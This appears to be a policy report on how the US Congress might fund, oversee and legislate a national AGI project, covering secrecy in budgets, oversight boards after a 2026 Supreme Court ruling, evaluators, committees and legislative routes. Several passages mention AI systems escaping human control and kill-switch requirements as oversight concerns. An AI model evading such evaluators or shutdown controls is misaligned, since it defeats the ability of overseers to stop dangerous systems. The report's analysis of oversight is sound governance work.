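The classified budget is now far larger than anything Congress hid in 1944. The government publishes only the total for intelligence, which was about $106 billion in fiscal year 2024. The Pentagon's other accounts contain more classified money, and the annual defense bill funds both. Congress also still approves money under vague descriptions. The 2027 temporary funding law does not specify which "National Security Systems" would receive the $2.853 billion.

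Edmondson found people in Congress who thought a secret of this kind would leak today because a member would want the attention. She was less sure because, in her experience, senior members of the intelligence and armed services committees tend to keep secrets, and most other members wouldn't receive the information.

The size of the appropriation would threaten secrecy more than leaks by members of Congress would. A $122 billion project would cost more than the entire 2024 intelligence budget, so putting it there would more than double a total that the government must publish. It would also take up 11 percent of the Senate's proposed 2027 defense bill, more than ten times the share of federal spending that $800 million represented in 1944. Appropriators could probably hide a research program costing a few billion dollars, or perhaps more if they divided it among many accounts.

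A consolidated project would be visible even if its budget were secret. Thousands of employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would learn that they had a new employer or new orders, and Alphabet's shareholders would expect to know what had happened to its AI lab. Nvidia reports its sales every quarter, and a data center drawing several gigawatts needs power lines and local permits. Congress could still classify what the models could do and how much of a public computing budget went to military work.

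## Who would oversee the project

Even if the public knew that a national AGI project existed, only insiders would know what its models could do and how officials were using them. Congress would have to give some outsiders access to that information and give someone the power to stop the work. A Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 made it much harder to give both the access and the power to a body that the president does not control.

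### The commission in S. 4825

S. 4825, Sanders's sovereign wealth fund bill, describes a governing board in detail. Under the U.S. Senate text, the president would appoint its seven commissioners with the Senate's consent, but only from lists that congressional leaders gave him. The Senate majority leader would write four of the lists, including the one for the chair, and the speaker of the House would write the other three. Besides the chair and vice chair, the board would have one seat each for labor, institutional investing, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security. For those five seats, the leaders would have to consult a relevant committee's chair and its senior minority member.

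No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party. They would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

The bill sets no minimum length for the lists, so a leader could submit a single name and effectively make the appointment. Presidents of both parties have objected to such lists as an intrusion on their power to appoint officials. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, so if the new Congress passed the bill, all seven lists would come from Trump's opponents.

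Under the draft, commissioners could not own shares in the companies they oversaw or have worked for one in the previous two years. These restrictions are sensible for an investment fund, but they would be more of a problem for a board that had to judge whether a training run was safe, because they would exclude most of the people who know the current methods. The draft also contradicts itself by barring commissioners from sitting on company boards while requiring a yearly report on what commissioners on those boards have done.

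### What the Supreme Court decided

Eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a removal clause with the same wording in the Federal Trade Commission Act. The case, *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), arose after Trump fired the commission's two Democrats in March 2025. He had not accused them of misconduct, but told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

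The Court ruled 6–3 that the president must be able to remove such officials at will. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the precedent that had protected independent commissions for 90 years. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the whole executive power to one president, who must therefore control the people exercising it for him. The Federal Trade Commission exercises that power because it writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies.

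Roberts did not define the limits of executive power, and he left open the status of special courts such as the Tax Court. A separate decision the same day preserved the Federal Reserve's removal protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that similar clauses at dozens of other agencies are now on "precarious legal footing".

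The commission's lawyers could argue that S. 4825 gives it none of those three powers, and that it would only vote shares, as a pension fund does. But the commission would be part of the Treasury and would use its votes to pursue goals that Congress had set, such as worker welfare and public safety, which looks a lot like carrying out a law. Roberts also discussed the Sinking Fund Commission, which Congress created in 1790 to buy back government debt, and concluded that the president could remove even the vice president and the chief justice from it. An investment board therefore seems unlikely to be exempt from the president's removal power, and a board that could forbid a company to train a model would have an even weaker case.

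So the commission in S. 4825 probably could not be independent of the president, though it would still exist. In earlier cases the Court struck down the invalid removal clause and left the rest of the law in force. If it did the same here, the president could fire the people who held half the votes in every large AI company. Congress would then have given the president control over powers it meant for an independent commission. Justice Neil Gorsuch warned in a concurring opinion that Congress might need a veto-proof majority to take such powers back.

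### Protecting a board that the president can fire

Congress could guard against this by adding a clause that cancels the commission's voting rights if a court strikes down the limit on removal. The clause would at least prevent the president from gaining control of those rights, although courts have seldom had to apply such clauses.

The Congressional Research Service describes other options that don't depend on job protection. The Senate can refuse to confirm nominees. Congress can also set how many members must be present for a board to act (a quorum) or require more than a simple majority vote. On a seven-member board with at most four members from one party, a five-vote rule would force the majority to persuade at least one member from outside that party.

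A party limit does little without such a rule, because the president could fire the other party's three members and leave their seats empty. The Securities and Exchange Commission already has three Republicans and no Democrats, according to Cooley's *Supreme Court Expands Presidential Authority Over Independent Federal Agencies*. This is legal because the statute limits each party to three of the five seats but doesn't require that any go to the other party. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) expects party limits and fixed terms to face court challenges of their own.

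These voting rules could also leave an agency unable to act. That protects the public only if the project needs the board's approval to proceed. If a large training run needed five votes, a president who fired three members would stop his own project until the Senate confirmed at least one replacement. If the run could go ahead unless the board objected, the same firings would leave the board unable to stop it. The law should therefore require approval in advance, although a hostile Senate could then shut the project down by refusing to confirm anyone.

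### Inspectors general, evaluators and whistleblowers

An inspector general audits and investigates an agency from the inside, and reports to both its head and Congress. An inspector general for the project could demand records from the labs and interview staff, but could not halt a training run. The secretary of defense can block a sensitive investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general, but must explain the decision to Congress.

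Inspectors general have little job security. The president must give Congress 30 days' notice before removing one, but in 2025 Trump fired 17 without doing so, according to the website PolicyRisk. A federal judge later found the firings unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors who sued, partly because Trump could give the notice and fire them again.

Outside evaluators would test the models for dangerous abilities. They would need clearances and access to unreleased models, including versions without safeguards. If the project's director hired the evaluators, the director could choose lenient ones or cancel their contract after a bad result.

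Congress could avoid this by employing some evaluators itself. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, is an example. Its head serves a 15-year term, and the president can't fire him. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not give that official executive power, because Congress can remove him. Evaluators who worked for Congress could therefore report a dangerous model without fear that the president would fire them, but they could not order anyone to turn it off.

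Whistleblowers might learn of a problem before any evaluator did. An intelligence agency employee can take an urgent concern to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence sent the committees a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine about three weeks after that deadline.

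Federal employees have also become much more afraid to report wrongdoing. Bednar (2026), in *Slaughter's Silence*, cites a recent survey in which only 22.5 percent were confident they could report a suspected violation without retaliation. In a 2024 survey, 72 percent said they could do so without fear of reprisal. The question was worded differently in the two surveys, so the real decline may be somewhat smaller.

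*Slaughter* could make this worse. Bednar thinks the ruling should be read to cover only top officials, but Roberts wrote more broadly of the president's "subordinates" and did not mention the civil service. The ruling probably would not affect researchers at a contractor-run laboratory, which is another reason to choose one.

### Which committees would have a claim

The armed services committees would claim jurisdiction over any project in the Pentagon or the nuclear weapons laboratories. The intelligence committees would want to oversee the protection of the model weights and any use of the models for spying. The Senate Commerce Committee handles much of civilian AI policy, and the energy committees could base a claim on the national laboratories. The appropriations committees would control the annual budget, wherever the project was.

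| Body | What it could see | What it could stop | Who could remove its members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governing board | Whatever the law entitles it to see | Training runs, if they need its approval | The president |
| Inspector general | Records and staff | Nothing directly | The president, after notice |
| Evaluators the project hires | Models the director shows them | Nothing directly | The director |
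| Evaluators working for Congress | Models the law opens to them | Nothing directly | Congress |
| Armed services and intelligence committees | Classified reports and briefings | Nothing without a new law | Their own chamber |
| Appropriations committees | The budget, including its classified part | Future money, if Congress agrees | Their own chamber |

Congress controls a running program most reliably through its funding. If the project needs a new appropriation every year, opponents only have to stop a bill from passing, which is much easier than passing one. If Congress funded the first year or two in the authorizing law, it would give up that control until much of the work was done.

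Congress could keep some control by withholding part of that money until officials deliver a particular document, such as a safety case for the next model. It often does this with defense programs. It could not make the money depend on a committee's approval, because the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling against legislative vetoes also applies to committees.

### How few members might know

The Pentagon could run the project as a special access program, which limits access to people on an approved list, so a top secret clearance alone is not enough. Before starting one, the secretary of defense must notify the armed services and appropriations committees and wait 30 days. The committees don't have to approve the program, but the wait could give them time to object or start writing a bill. After that, they receive a yearly report on the program's cost and progress.

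For the most sensitive programs, the secretary can waive the normal reporting and inform only the chair and senior minority member of each committee and of the two defense appropriations subcommittees. That is at most 12 of the 535 members of Congress, not many more than the seven or eight who knew about the Manhattan Project's funding in 1944. If the president used the models in a covert operation abroad, he could in extraordinary circumstances tell only the eight members who lead the two chambers and their intelligence committees.

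These members can't easily get advice. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, learned of a secret surveillance program. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and that he could not fully evaluate the program without consulting his staff, which he was not allowed to do. A senator who had to judge the safety of an AGI system alone would probably do worse.

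The authorizing law could forbid the secretary to waive reporting for this project. It could also guarantee each committee several technical experts with full access.

### The dispute over a new committee

With so many committees involved, several senators wanted a new one for AI. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, September 2026) reports on a proposal from Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat from New Mexico. *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee* (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego) describes a similar plan from Gallego, also a Democrat, for a committee with subpoena power that would recommend legislation.

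The idea became part of a leadership contest after the November elections, when Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Chuck Schumer for Senate majority leader. On November 19, the Colorado Democrat Hickenlooper (2026) wrote to both men that the Senate should consider a select committee on AI that would complement the existing committees and have "the power and resources" to keep up with the technology. By the next day, Senate Democrats were debating how to set limits on AI quickly, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). The Republican Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee until January, objected to a new committee, and the Democrat Ron Wyden had questions about it.

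Van Hollen replied by proposing a bipartisan joint committee of the House and Senate, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). He also wants to strengthen the existing committees and revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science from the 1970s until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. That office could employ the independent evaluators. Schumer's spokesperson said the senator was already preparing an AI agenda with the incoming committee chairs.

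None of these plans settles whether the new committee could write bills. That power depends on the resolution that creates the committee, not on a label such as "select". The Senate's Select Committee on Intelligence sends a bill to the floor nearly every year, while the Senate's Special Committee on Aging can only study and investigate. Gallego's committee would make recommendations, which other committees would have to turn into bills. Van Hollen wants the joint committee to develop legislation, but its drafts would still go to the ordinary committees unless both chambers gave it the authority that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had.

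A committee that could only investigate would be easier to create than one with legislative power, because no chair would lose jurisdiction. It could question the project's managers under oath and build a staff who understood the models. It would do little to speed up an authorizing law, since every existing committee would keep its claim to the bill. A committee with legislative power could speed up the law more, but creating it would start with a fight over jurisdiction.

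Its members might also oppose the project. Hickenlooper suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, and Van Hollen called for prohibiting forms of it that could let AI agents escape human control. In many takeoff scenarios, that kind of research is the main reason for a national project.

Another disagreement is about secrecy. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, argue that Schumer made a serious mistake in 2023 by conducting much of the Senate's work on AI in private, off-the-record meetings. A committee overseeing a classified project would have to hold some closed hearings, but that doesn't justify writing the authorizing law in private, as officials did with the May-Johnson bill.

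### Conditions on government shares

Congress has a more modest model in its current National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. The Pentagon has been buying shares in private companies, including a $400 million stake in the rare earth producer MP Materials in 2025. In June 2026, a Senate defense panel proposed an oversight board, mandatory briefings and limits on these direct investments, according to *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026).

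The same approach could work for government shares in AI labs. Briefings suit a secret project better than the disclosure rule in S. 4825, under which the commission would publish its votes every quarter. Foreign governments would learn of a vote to move a lab's computing power to military work if it were published, whereas officials could brief Congress in private. But a briefing only informs members of Congress, possibly after the vote has taken effect. Congress should require advance notice of a merger or a transfer of model weights, as it does for special access programs.

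### Concentrated power and delay

Roberts's case for presidential control is somewhat persuasive. One person can act faster than a board, and Roberts argued that if the president is in charge, voters know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". But voters can't blame a president for decisions they never hear about, so the argument is much weaker for a secret project.

AGI would also weaken an informal check on presidents. A president who wanted to spy on his political opponents today would need help from many officials, and any of them could refuse or tell a reporter. If AI systems did the work, he would need only the few people who controlled them. An inspector general might discover the spying months later. Congress should therefore require the board's approval for major new uses of the models as well as for training them.

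The board's reviews could delay the project substantially. If the board took two weeks for each of three reviews, it would add 42 days to a 100-day training run. A project that trained two models a year would lose almost three months. Evaluators could reduce the delay by testing early versions while training continued, so that the board had most of the evidence before the run ended. The project could accept the remaining delay if it had a lead of a year, but the delay would be hard to defend if a rival were only a few weeks behind.

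Setting up the board could take longer than any single review. The Senate often needs months to confirm nominees, and if the project could not train a model without its board, training would have to wait until then. Congress could let officials the Senate has already confirmed for other jobs fill the seats for the first few months. But these officials would already answer to the president, like the leaders of the SI Force, so they would be unlikely to refuse him. The law could limit that risk by barring the temporary board from approving any model larger than those the labs had already trained.

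## Procedural routes through Congress and the votes available

Each safeguard in an AGI bill would win some votes and lose others, and the number of votes needed would depend on the procedure the sponsors chose. They could introduce a separate bill, attach the project to the annual defense policy bill or a spending bill, or use reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The other three routes normally need 60 senators. However, reconciliation's rules would remove most of the clauses that distinguish a merger of the labs from a very large grant program.

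### The votes from January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and take over on January 3, 2027. Early the morning after the vote, they had 220 seats in the House and 53 in the Senate, counting two independents, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026). Some races were still undecided, so the final majorities may be larger. The table uses these early figures and assumes that every member votes and Democrats stay united.

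| Step | House votes | House Republicans needed | Senate votes | Senate Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending debate | 218 | None | 60 | 7 |
| Passing a bill | 218 | None | 51 | None |
| Overriding a veto | 290 | 70 | 67 | 14 |

Democrats probably would not be united on a national AGI project, and a bill that Trump supported could start with Republican votes instead. With all 47 Republican senators in favor, the bill would need 13 Democrats to reach 60 votes. In the House, 215 Republicans and three Democrats could pass it, but Hakeem Jeffries, the presumptive Democratic speaker, could refuse to hold a vote unless 218 members signed a discharge petition to force one.

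Trump is more likely to object to limits on a project than to the project itself, since he would run it. If Democrats included a board that could refuse a training run, he could veto the bill and ask for one without the board. Democrats would then need 14 Republican senators and 70 Republican representatives to override his veto.

When the new Congress begins on January 3, every bill that has not passed dies, including S. 4825 and S. 2938, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

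### A separate bill

A separate bill could contain every clause a consolidated project needs, from the antitrust exemption to the limits on private training. It is also the easiest kind of bill to block, because nothing else depends on its passage.

In the Senate, a bill's supporters usually have to win a vote on cloture, which ends debate. Sixteen senators sign a cloture motion, the Senate votes on it on the second day of session after that, and 60 senators must vote in favor. Opponents can then use up to 30 more hours before the Senate moves on. They can also force supporters to repeat the procedure, first to begin considering the bill and again to finish. A minority that is certain to lose can therefore still delay a bill by more than a week. The Senate can skip these steps by unanimous consent, but any senator can object.

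A simple majority of senators could abolish the 60-vote requirement, as earlier majorities did for nominations. Trump urged Republicans to do so during the 2025 shutdown. Abolishing it would help less in 2027 than in 2025, because Democrats could pass a bill with 51 votes but would still need Trump's signature or 67 votes to override his veto.

The House has no such requirement, but AI bills have trouble there too. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by September 17. Leaders have limited floor time and little reason to use it on a bill that may fail in the Senate.

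Even a popular bill can pass one chamber and stall in the other. In March 2024 the House voted 352–65 to force the sale of TikTok, but the Senate did not take up that bill. The next month, House leaders put a revised version into a package of aid to Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan, and it became law within days. A bill to take over OpenAI and Google DeepMind would be far more contentious, so its sponsors would probably try to attach it to a similar package.

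### The annual defense bill

The NDAA is the usual choice. Congress has passed one every year since 1961, and members of both parties add unrelated measures to it because they expect it to pass. Trump vetoed the fiscal 2021 bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him, the only time it did so in his first term.

An NDAA could plausibly create an AGI program inside the Pentagon, authorize multiyear contracts, relax hiring rules and set up an oversight board. The fiscal 2026 NDAA already requires a Pentagon steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI. A tax on company shares, an antitrust exemption or a nationwide limit on private training would be harder to add, because other committees are responsible for those subjects and could object. The project would also need a second bill to fund it.

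Adding a provision to the NDAA can fail. In November 2025 House Republican leaders tried to add a ban on many state AI laws to the fiscal 2026 NDAA, and Trump publicly asked Congress to pass such a ban. Democrats and several Republican governors objected. By early December House Majority Leader Steve Scalise had conceded that the NDAA was not the best place for it. The Senate passed the final bill 77–20 without the ban.

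The president and the House leadership supported the ban, but the people managing the NDAA needed votes from both parties and would not risk the whole bill for one addition. A clause merging the labs would probably be left out too if either party's leaders opposed it. A smaller program that both armed services committees wanted would have a much better chance.

The fiscal 2027 NDAA has had trouble passing. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version in July 2026 to protest the war with Iran, according to ABC News' *Senate Democrats block $1 trillion defense bill in protest over Iran war* (2026). The following week the House passed its own version 216–212, mostly along party lines. Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that House Republicans had also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, which would tighten voter identification rules. Senate Republican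 leaders had already said they lacked the votes for that act.

The NDAA was still not law in early December. On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step toward combining it with a temporary spending bill and a farm bill, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). Thune said the NDAA could pass "if we have a legislative vehicle for it to ride on". Lawmakers usually attach other measures to the NDAA, but now it needed to be attached to another bill. The negotiators hoped to publish a text that weekend, before government funding ran out on December 11.

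A supporter of an AGI project would have little chance of adding it to this package, which was nearly finished. A new program to merge several of the country's most valuable companies would reopen every bargain in it. The next NDAA would be a better opportunity, but members normally begin work on it in the spring and finish in December. If a crisis began just after Congress finished one NDAA, supporters would have to wait almost a year for the next or find another route.

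### A spending or emergency bill

A spending bill can provide the money that an NDAA can't, and a shutdown deadline gives Congress a reason to finish it. Both chambers have rules against writing new policy into appropriations bills, but their leaders regularly get around them. In principle, a single spending package could authorize the whole project, including the power to merge labs, and fund its first year. The TikTok law is a good precedent, since Congress passed it as part of an unrelated foreign aid package.

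An emergency spending bill would be the natural choice after a shock such as a major AI accident or the theft of a leading model. Members who would never vote for nationalization in ordinary times might accept it as part of a response to an attack. Most would have little time to read the bill, which would help its sponsors but might produce a badly designed project.

The minority party can also demand concessions in return for its votes. In the December 2026 talks, Democrats wanted to block funding for offensive operations against Iran in return for supporting other Pentagon money. Rosenberg and Rainey reported that Senate Republicans were warming to the idea, but that it was unclear whether Trump and House Republicans would accept it. A bill to fund an AGI project would invite the same kind of bargain. For instance, Democrats could agree to the funding on condition that the president not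 use the models for domestic surveillance.

A spending bill would therefore be the best route for a project that the leaders of both parties already wanted. It would not help much if the leaders disagreed, because either side could threaten a shutdown over the project.

### Reconciliation and the Byrd rule

To use reconciliation, the House and Senate first adopt a budget resolution with instructions for particular committees to change spending or taxes by certain amounts. Those committees write a bill, which the Senate can debate for no more than 20 hours before voting on amendments and then on the bill itself. The president doesn't sign the budget resolution but can veto the bill.

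The Byrd rule keeps non-budget policy out of reconciliation bills. A provision breaks the rule if it does not change federal spending or revenue, or if its budget effect is "merely incidental" to its policy purpose. It can also break the rule if it falls outside the responsibilities of the committee that wrote it, or if it adds to deficits after the years the bill covers. When a senator objects to a provision, the presiding officer normally follows the advice of the Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan expert on the rules. If the officer upholds the objection, the provision comes out unless 60 senators vote to keep it, and the rest of the bill goes forward.

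A provision can fail the "incidental" test even if it has large effects on the budget. In 2021 Democrats tried to raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour through reconciliation. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the increase would add $54 billion to deficits over ten years, but the parliamentarian still ruled it out because its main purpose was to regulate wages.

A law to merge the labs would lose most of its legal powers under this test:

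| Clause | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Money for chips, power and staff | Stays | Direct federal spending |
| Loans for data centers | Stays | The expected losses count as spending |
| Tax that companies pay in shares | Probably stays | Raises revenue, though its value is hard to estimate |
| Rules for voting those shares | Probably struck | Mainly about control of companies |
| Order to merge labs | Struck | Any budget effect is incidental |
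| Antitrust exemption | Struck | Little or no budget effect |
| Limits on private training | Struck | Regulation |
| Secrecy and clearances | Struck | Little or no budget effect |
| Board approval of training runs | Struck | Controls how the project works, not its cost |
| Special court procedures | Struck | Little or no budget effect |

The government would have money and perhaps a large block of shares that it could not use to direct the companies. Any spending after the period the bill covers, usually ten years, would also need matching savings, but this would hardly affect a project meant to last two or three years.

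Congress tested the limits of the Byrd rule in the 2025 tax bill. The House version would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, which had little to do with the federal budget. In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on $500 million in new federal money, so states could keep their AI laws if they gave up the funds. The parliamentarian allowed it. But Marsha Blackburn, who had negotiated a five-year compromise with Cruz, withdrew her support, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban, with Cruz in the majority.

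The same drafting method could work for a national project. Congress could offer chips and money only to labs that agreed to share their models and work under federal direction. A struggling lab might accept, but the leading lab could probably raise money elsewhere. Congress could also tax private training runs, but a tax high enough to stop them all would raise no money, and the parliamentarian might treat it as regulation.

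A party using reconciliation also needs a reliable majority. On November 18 Thune said it was an "open question" whether Republicans had the votes to pass a large defense package along party lines, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass*. After January 3 Democrats will write the budget resolutions. Reconciliation would then help only with a project that both the Democrats and Trump wanted but that fewer than seven Republican senators would support, which is hard to imagine.

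### What members of Congress are proposing

By December 2026 several members had proposed strong federal controls on frontier AI. Four bills show the range:

| Bill | Sponsors | Approach | Who would check models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence ban | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Permanent ban and a pause | A new cabinet department |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (Democrat) | Evaluations without binding federal safety standards | Independent organizations |
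| SAFE AI Act, draft | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Binding safety standards and limits on the pace of development | Government evaluators inside the labs |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | A license before release | Independent organizations |

*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the bill's ban would be permanent. A national AGI project would need an exemption from it.

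The history of the FRONTIER Act shows how quickly the politics of state AI laws changed. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft in June 2026 that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the 269-page draft would have required audits of frontier labs twice a year, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Labor unions and consumer advocates also opposed it.

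Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act the next month, with Trahan and Republican Scott Franklin among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the bill would vary requirements by developer size and set uniform national standards for audits and incident reports, to avoid a patchwork of state rules. By December Trahan had her own revised version, which leaves stronger state laws in force. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an issue of the newsletter Transformer, reported that she was still talking to Obernolte but that he had not signed on.

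Hashim and colleagues compare the revised FRONTIER Act with the SAFE and MONITOR bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Its sponsors first published an outline on November 19. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties for violations and emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Beyer was still asking experts for comments on the text and working with the responsible committees.

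The later draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. It would hold developers liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed other people. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grew and to keep humans involved in research, which would in effect ban fully automated AI research. But most of these measures would take effect only 18 months after enactment, which could be too late in a takeoff scenario. The commerce secretary's emergency power to stop models would begin almost immediately.

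Other members want narrower laws. A "kill switch" bill introduced in July by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). In September, senators were negotiating a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but also override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

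None of these bills would create a national project. They would let officials stop a company from releasing a model, but would not let them order its engineers to work with a competitor's engineers or move its chips into a shared program. They provide no money to train a model and no way to buy a lab. The SAFE draft would give the government the most useful starting point, because its evaluators would already know the labs and their unreleased models.

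Passing a bill to regulate AI could make it harder for the president to take over a lab without Congress. If Congress set up licensing and emergency stop orders for AI, a lab that the president seized could argue that Congress had considered the danger and chosen regulation instead. That would leave him in much the same position as Truman in the steel case. A law meant as a first step toward a national project would need to state plainly that it left stronger measures open.

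### Where the White House, the companies and the parties stand

Trump does not appear to have asked Congress for a consolidated project. The White House has spent more effort on overriding state AI laws than on any plan to take over the labs. After Congress left the ban on state AI laws out of the fiscal 2026 NDAA, Trump signed an order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court. His administration has since become more willing to supervise the companies. The SI Force, his AI policy group, gave frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act's licenses would in effect put the administration's current approach into law.

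Not all of Trump's advisers welcome more regulation. In November Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside labs and let the government block risky training. Labs would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would protect the companies they were supposed to control. Amodei opposes a general pause, and his plan would leave the labs as separate companies.

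Sacks's objection could apply to a national project too. A merger would remove the main competitors of whichever lab ended up in charge and might also give it government money. The large cloud companies would worry instead that the government might take their data centers or their best customers, and would presumably lobby against the bill.

Democrats mostly want stronger rules, but they differ over how far to go. Sanders and Casar want a ban, while Trahan's bill would not set binding safety standards. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Schiff wondered whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel" and favored independent monitors inside AI companies. Many Democrats will also be reluctant to give Trump new powers. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) expected both chambers to conduct investigations during his last two years.

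Republicans are more divided about regulation itself. Cruz has tried to stop states from regulating AI. But Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, who wrote S. 2938, pressed congressional leaders in September for a vote on their AI legislation (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Moran argues that Republicans should answer voters' worries before the 2028 election with safeguards that still let the country move fast.

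Voters seem to favor caution. A poll published by Transformer in December 2026 found that they want the next president to support an AI slowdown. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, about four in five Americans wanted the government to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly. But about as many thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Supporters of a national project could cite the desire for more advanced AI, and opponents could cite the support for safety rules, but neither question was about government ownership or a merger of the labs.

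### What could create a majority, and what would divide it

The easiest coalition to imagine would form around China. If intelligence agencies reported that a Chinese lab had overtaken the American ones, Republicans who dislike regulation might accept a national project as a defense program, and enough Democrats might join them to reach 60 votes. The two parties already share some of these concerns. At a Senate hearing on December 3, members of both attacked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over national security risks, and Gallego told him, "I think you sold out your country". The hearing suggests that senators in both parties would listen to an argument about chips and China, though voting to merge several other companies would be a much larger step than criticizing one.

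This coalition would want speed and secrecy. It would lose members who worry mainly about losing control of AI, especially if the bill left out mandatory pauses. It would also have to explain why several labs that had fallen behind separately would catch up faster together. The best answer would be that they could pool their chips, but the leading lab might reply that a difficult reorganization during a race would slow it down.

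If an AI system caused many deaths or escaped its developer's control, a different coalition might form among members of both parties who decided that private companies should no longer build such systems. Some would want the government to take over the work, and others would want the work to stop. The second group would probably be larger, since members responded to warnings in 2026 with bills proposing licenses, shutdown powers and a ban. A bill that first stopped private training and then allowed research only in a national laboratory might win votes from both groups. They would disagree again when the laboratory asked for permission to build a system more powerful than the one that had caused the disaster.

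Public ownership also has some appeal on both sides. Sanders wants the public to own half of the large AI companies, and the Trump administration has already taken a stake in Intel. A bill could offer voters a share of the profits in exchange for federal control. But many Republicans would oppose taking the shares without payment, and many Democrats would oppose paying hundreds of billions of dollars to the companies' owners. Trump would also want to control the shares, while Democrats would want an independent board to control them. The Supreme Court's *Slaughter* ruling has made such a board much harder to create.

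Overriding state laws could divide any of these coalitions, but a national project would need to override at least some of those laws, because a state could otherwise restrict its training runs. Senators who voted 99–1 against a broad ban on state AI laws might accept an exemption that covered only the project. Companies would press for a wider exemption that also protected their commercial products, and Democrats who had just removed such clauses from their own bills would have good reason to refuse. The sponsors would do better to write the first draft so that the exemption covers only work inside the project.

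## How long the CHIPS and Science Act took

None of the AI bills of 2026 has become law, so the best evidence of how fast Congress could create a national AGI project comes from older programs. The closest recent one is the CHIPS and Science Act, which gave $52.7 billion to the American semiconductor industry in 2022. Its supporters gave much the same reasons as people who want an AGI project, chiefly national security and fear of China. Congress approved the money 26 months after the first bill, and the Commerce Department made its first final award more than two years after that.

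The two ideas also have Mike Kuiken in common. When the Senate passed an early version of the act in June 2021, Chuck Schumer thanked Kuiken and another aide, saying he didn't think there would have been a bill without them, according to the Congressional Record's *Endless Frontier Act* (2021). Kuiken later brought the Manhattan Project idea to the US-China commission. In the 2021 debate, Senator Maria Cantwell wished for "a Leslie Groves of today".

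| Step | Date | Months since previous step | Months since introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction: CHIPS for America Act | June 10, 2020 | – | 0 |
| Enactment: program authorized without money | January 1, 2021 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Senate passes its competition bill | June 8, 2021 | 5.2 | 11.9 |
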